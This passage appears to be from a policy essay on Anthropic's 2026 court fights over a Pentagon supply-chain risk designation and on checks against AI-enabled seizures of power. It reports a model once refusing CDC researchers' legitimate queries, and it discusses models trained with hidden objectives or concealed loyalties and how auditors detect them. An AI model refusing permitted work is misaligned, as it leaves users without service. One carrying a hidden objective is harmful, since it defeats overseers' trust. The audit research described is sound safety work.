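Hegseth had used two laws for the designation, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. They reached opposite results:

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
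|---|---|---|
| Which law? | A defence procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticizing the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did the Pentagon's procedural errors matter? | Yes | No |
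| Result | A permanent injunction against the designation and related actions by agencies | The Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain |

In California, Judge Rita Lin first blocked the government's measures in March. Lin (2026) left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose other suppliers, as long as it did so lawfully. By her final ruling in August, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticized it in the press. Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and to a hearing before the penalties took effect.

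The appeals court in Washington was more willing to defer to the Pentagon, and in April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. It compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That worry is fair, but it also applies to Anthropic's competitors.

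In September the court ruled two to one against Anthropic. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The majority thought he could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people would die as a result, partly because Claude had once refused to answer researchers at another agency. According to the California order, that agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, and the company worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

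The government needed to win only one of the cases to keep Anthropic out of military contracts (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

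### An unelected veto or an official punishment

The government's best argument is that Dario Amodei, unlike the commander in chief, was not elected. It had asked for lawful uses only, so a private company would have set any limits beyond the law. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission in real time for any exception to the restrictions. If that is accurate, a commander might have had to wait for an executive's permission during a battle. A company with the only suitable model could use such terms to shape a country's military policy.

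Anthropic can answer that it had no veto, because the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Hegseth said so at the February meeting, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the switch. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If the government only wanted a supplier with fewer conditions, it could have ended the contract without banning Claude at the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or threatening the company with criminal consequences.

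The government was entitled to change suppliers, but its argument justifies little more. The ban on all business with military contractors looks like punishment, especially as officials kept negotiating with Anthropic and later arranged to use Mythos. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is closer to an ordinary choice of supplier, though it also affects subcontractors. But according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government could now use the 2018 law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what it wants. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

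Surveillance of the population and weapons that need no soldiers would both greatly help someone trying to rule without consent. This makes the dispute a useful test of whether having several companies protects the public, though it doesn't show that the Pentagon wanted these tools for that purpose.

Anthropic's refusal could not prevent either use, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. But Anthropic was able to refuse in public and go to court, where the government had to produce its emails and a thin four-page justification. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor. In a single state-owned project, Amodei would have been an official objecting to his superiors, probably in a classified memo, and they could have replaced him.

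### Whom the safeguards bind

A company's refusal is an unreliable safeguard, because the company can change its mind, as Anthropic did about its promise to pause. Other safeguards bind different people:

| Safeguard | Whom it binds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Divided authority | Leaders of companies, states or international bodies | The people who share power may all agree |
| Courts | Governments and companies | They are slow, and someone has to know enough to sue |
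| Legislatures | The executive and companies | Members may support the leader |
| Published rules for models | The model, and so everyone who uses it | The developer can change the rules or train another model |
| Whistleblower protection | Managers with something to hide | Automation leaves fewer witnesses |
| Outside audit | The developer, whether private or public | Auditors may not see how the developer trained the model |

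A company could divide authority so that no one person can change a model's training or give themselves special access. A government could buy models from several developers so that a hidden loyalty in one model would not affect the whole army.

Forethought also suggests ways to divide authority between projects. A central project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models almost as good as its best with competing companies. If there were several projects, the leader could be required to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would limit its lead but also give more groups access to dangerous models.

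Courts work better against gradual abuse than against a sudden seizure of power. Lin's first order came four weeks after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures, which is quick for a court, but Kapp's coup lasted only four days. Courts also need other people to carry out their rulings, and a ruler with obedient AI systems might be able to ignore the courts.

Congress could have settled the Pentagon dispute by writing the two restrictions into law. "All lawful uses" would then have excluded the restricted uses, and no company would have had to set its own limits. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives. Trump's November understanding with Xi on military AI sounds close to one of the conditions over which the Trump administration had blacklisted Anthropic, but it is too vague to replace a law.

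Published rules for AI models could partly replace the check on power that is lost when leaders no longer need the consent of soldiers and officials. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, its models should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But the document does not fully cover some models Anthropic trains for specialized uses, and such a rule may matter most for military models.

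The D.C. Circuit's ruling might let officials exclude AI models trained to refuse illegal orders. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority thought that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, and that this was enough to make it a supply-chain risk. Training a model to refuse illegal orders would also constrain operations. A law requiring military AI to refuse clearly illegal orders would solve this, since every supplier would have to obey it.

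Whistleblowers are most useful against a hidden loyalty, because a few people inside the developer would probably have to know about it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it is unclear whether a hidden loyalty would count as one. In a secret national project, staff could lawfully take classified evidence only to certain officials and members of Congress.

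Auditors need more access to a model than customers get. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. The objective was fairly harmless, and someone planning a coup would try harder to hide theirs. Because auditors under the White House accord report to the company's board, a chief executive who dominated the board could probably suppress a bad result.

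### What evidence would favour one project or several

Researchers could repeat the hidden-objective experiment with loyalties that skilled teams had tried hard to conceal. If independent auditors with full access nearly always found these loyalties, a single project would be less dangerous, because exposing them would not require rival developers. If auditors often missed them, it would be safer to have several developers whose models did not share the same hidden flaw.

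Government hackers could test security by trying to steal models from several companies that had adopted the strictest standards and from one heavily guarded government site. If they repeatedly broke into the companies but not the government site, the case for a single project would be much stronger.

The gap between the leading developers also matters, and it should be measured with unreleased models included. Having several projects protects the public only while the others are close enough to the leader to resist it. If automated research gave one company a lead of a year or more, the other projects might no longer provide that protection.

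If one developer thinks a government's next demand is wrong but the others quietly accept the same terms, having several companies under one government offers little more protection than a single project would. If some of the others also refuse, even after seeing what happened to Anthropic, the case for keeping the companies separate will be stronger.
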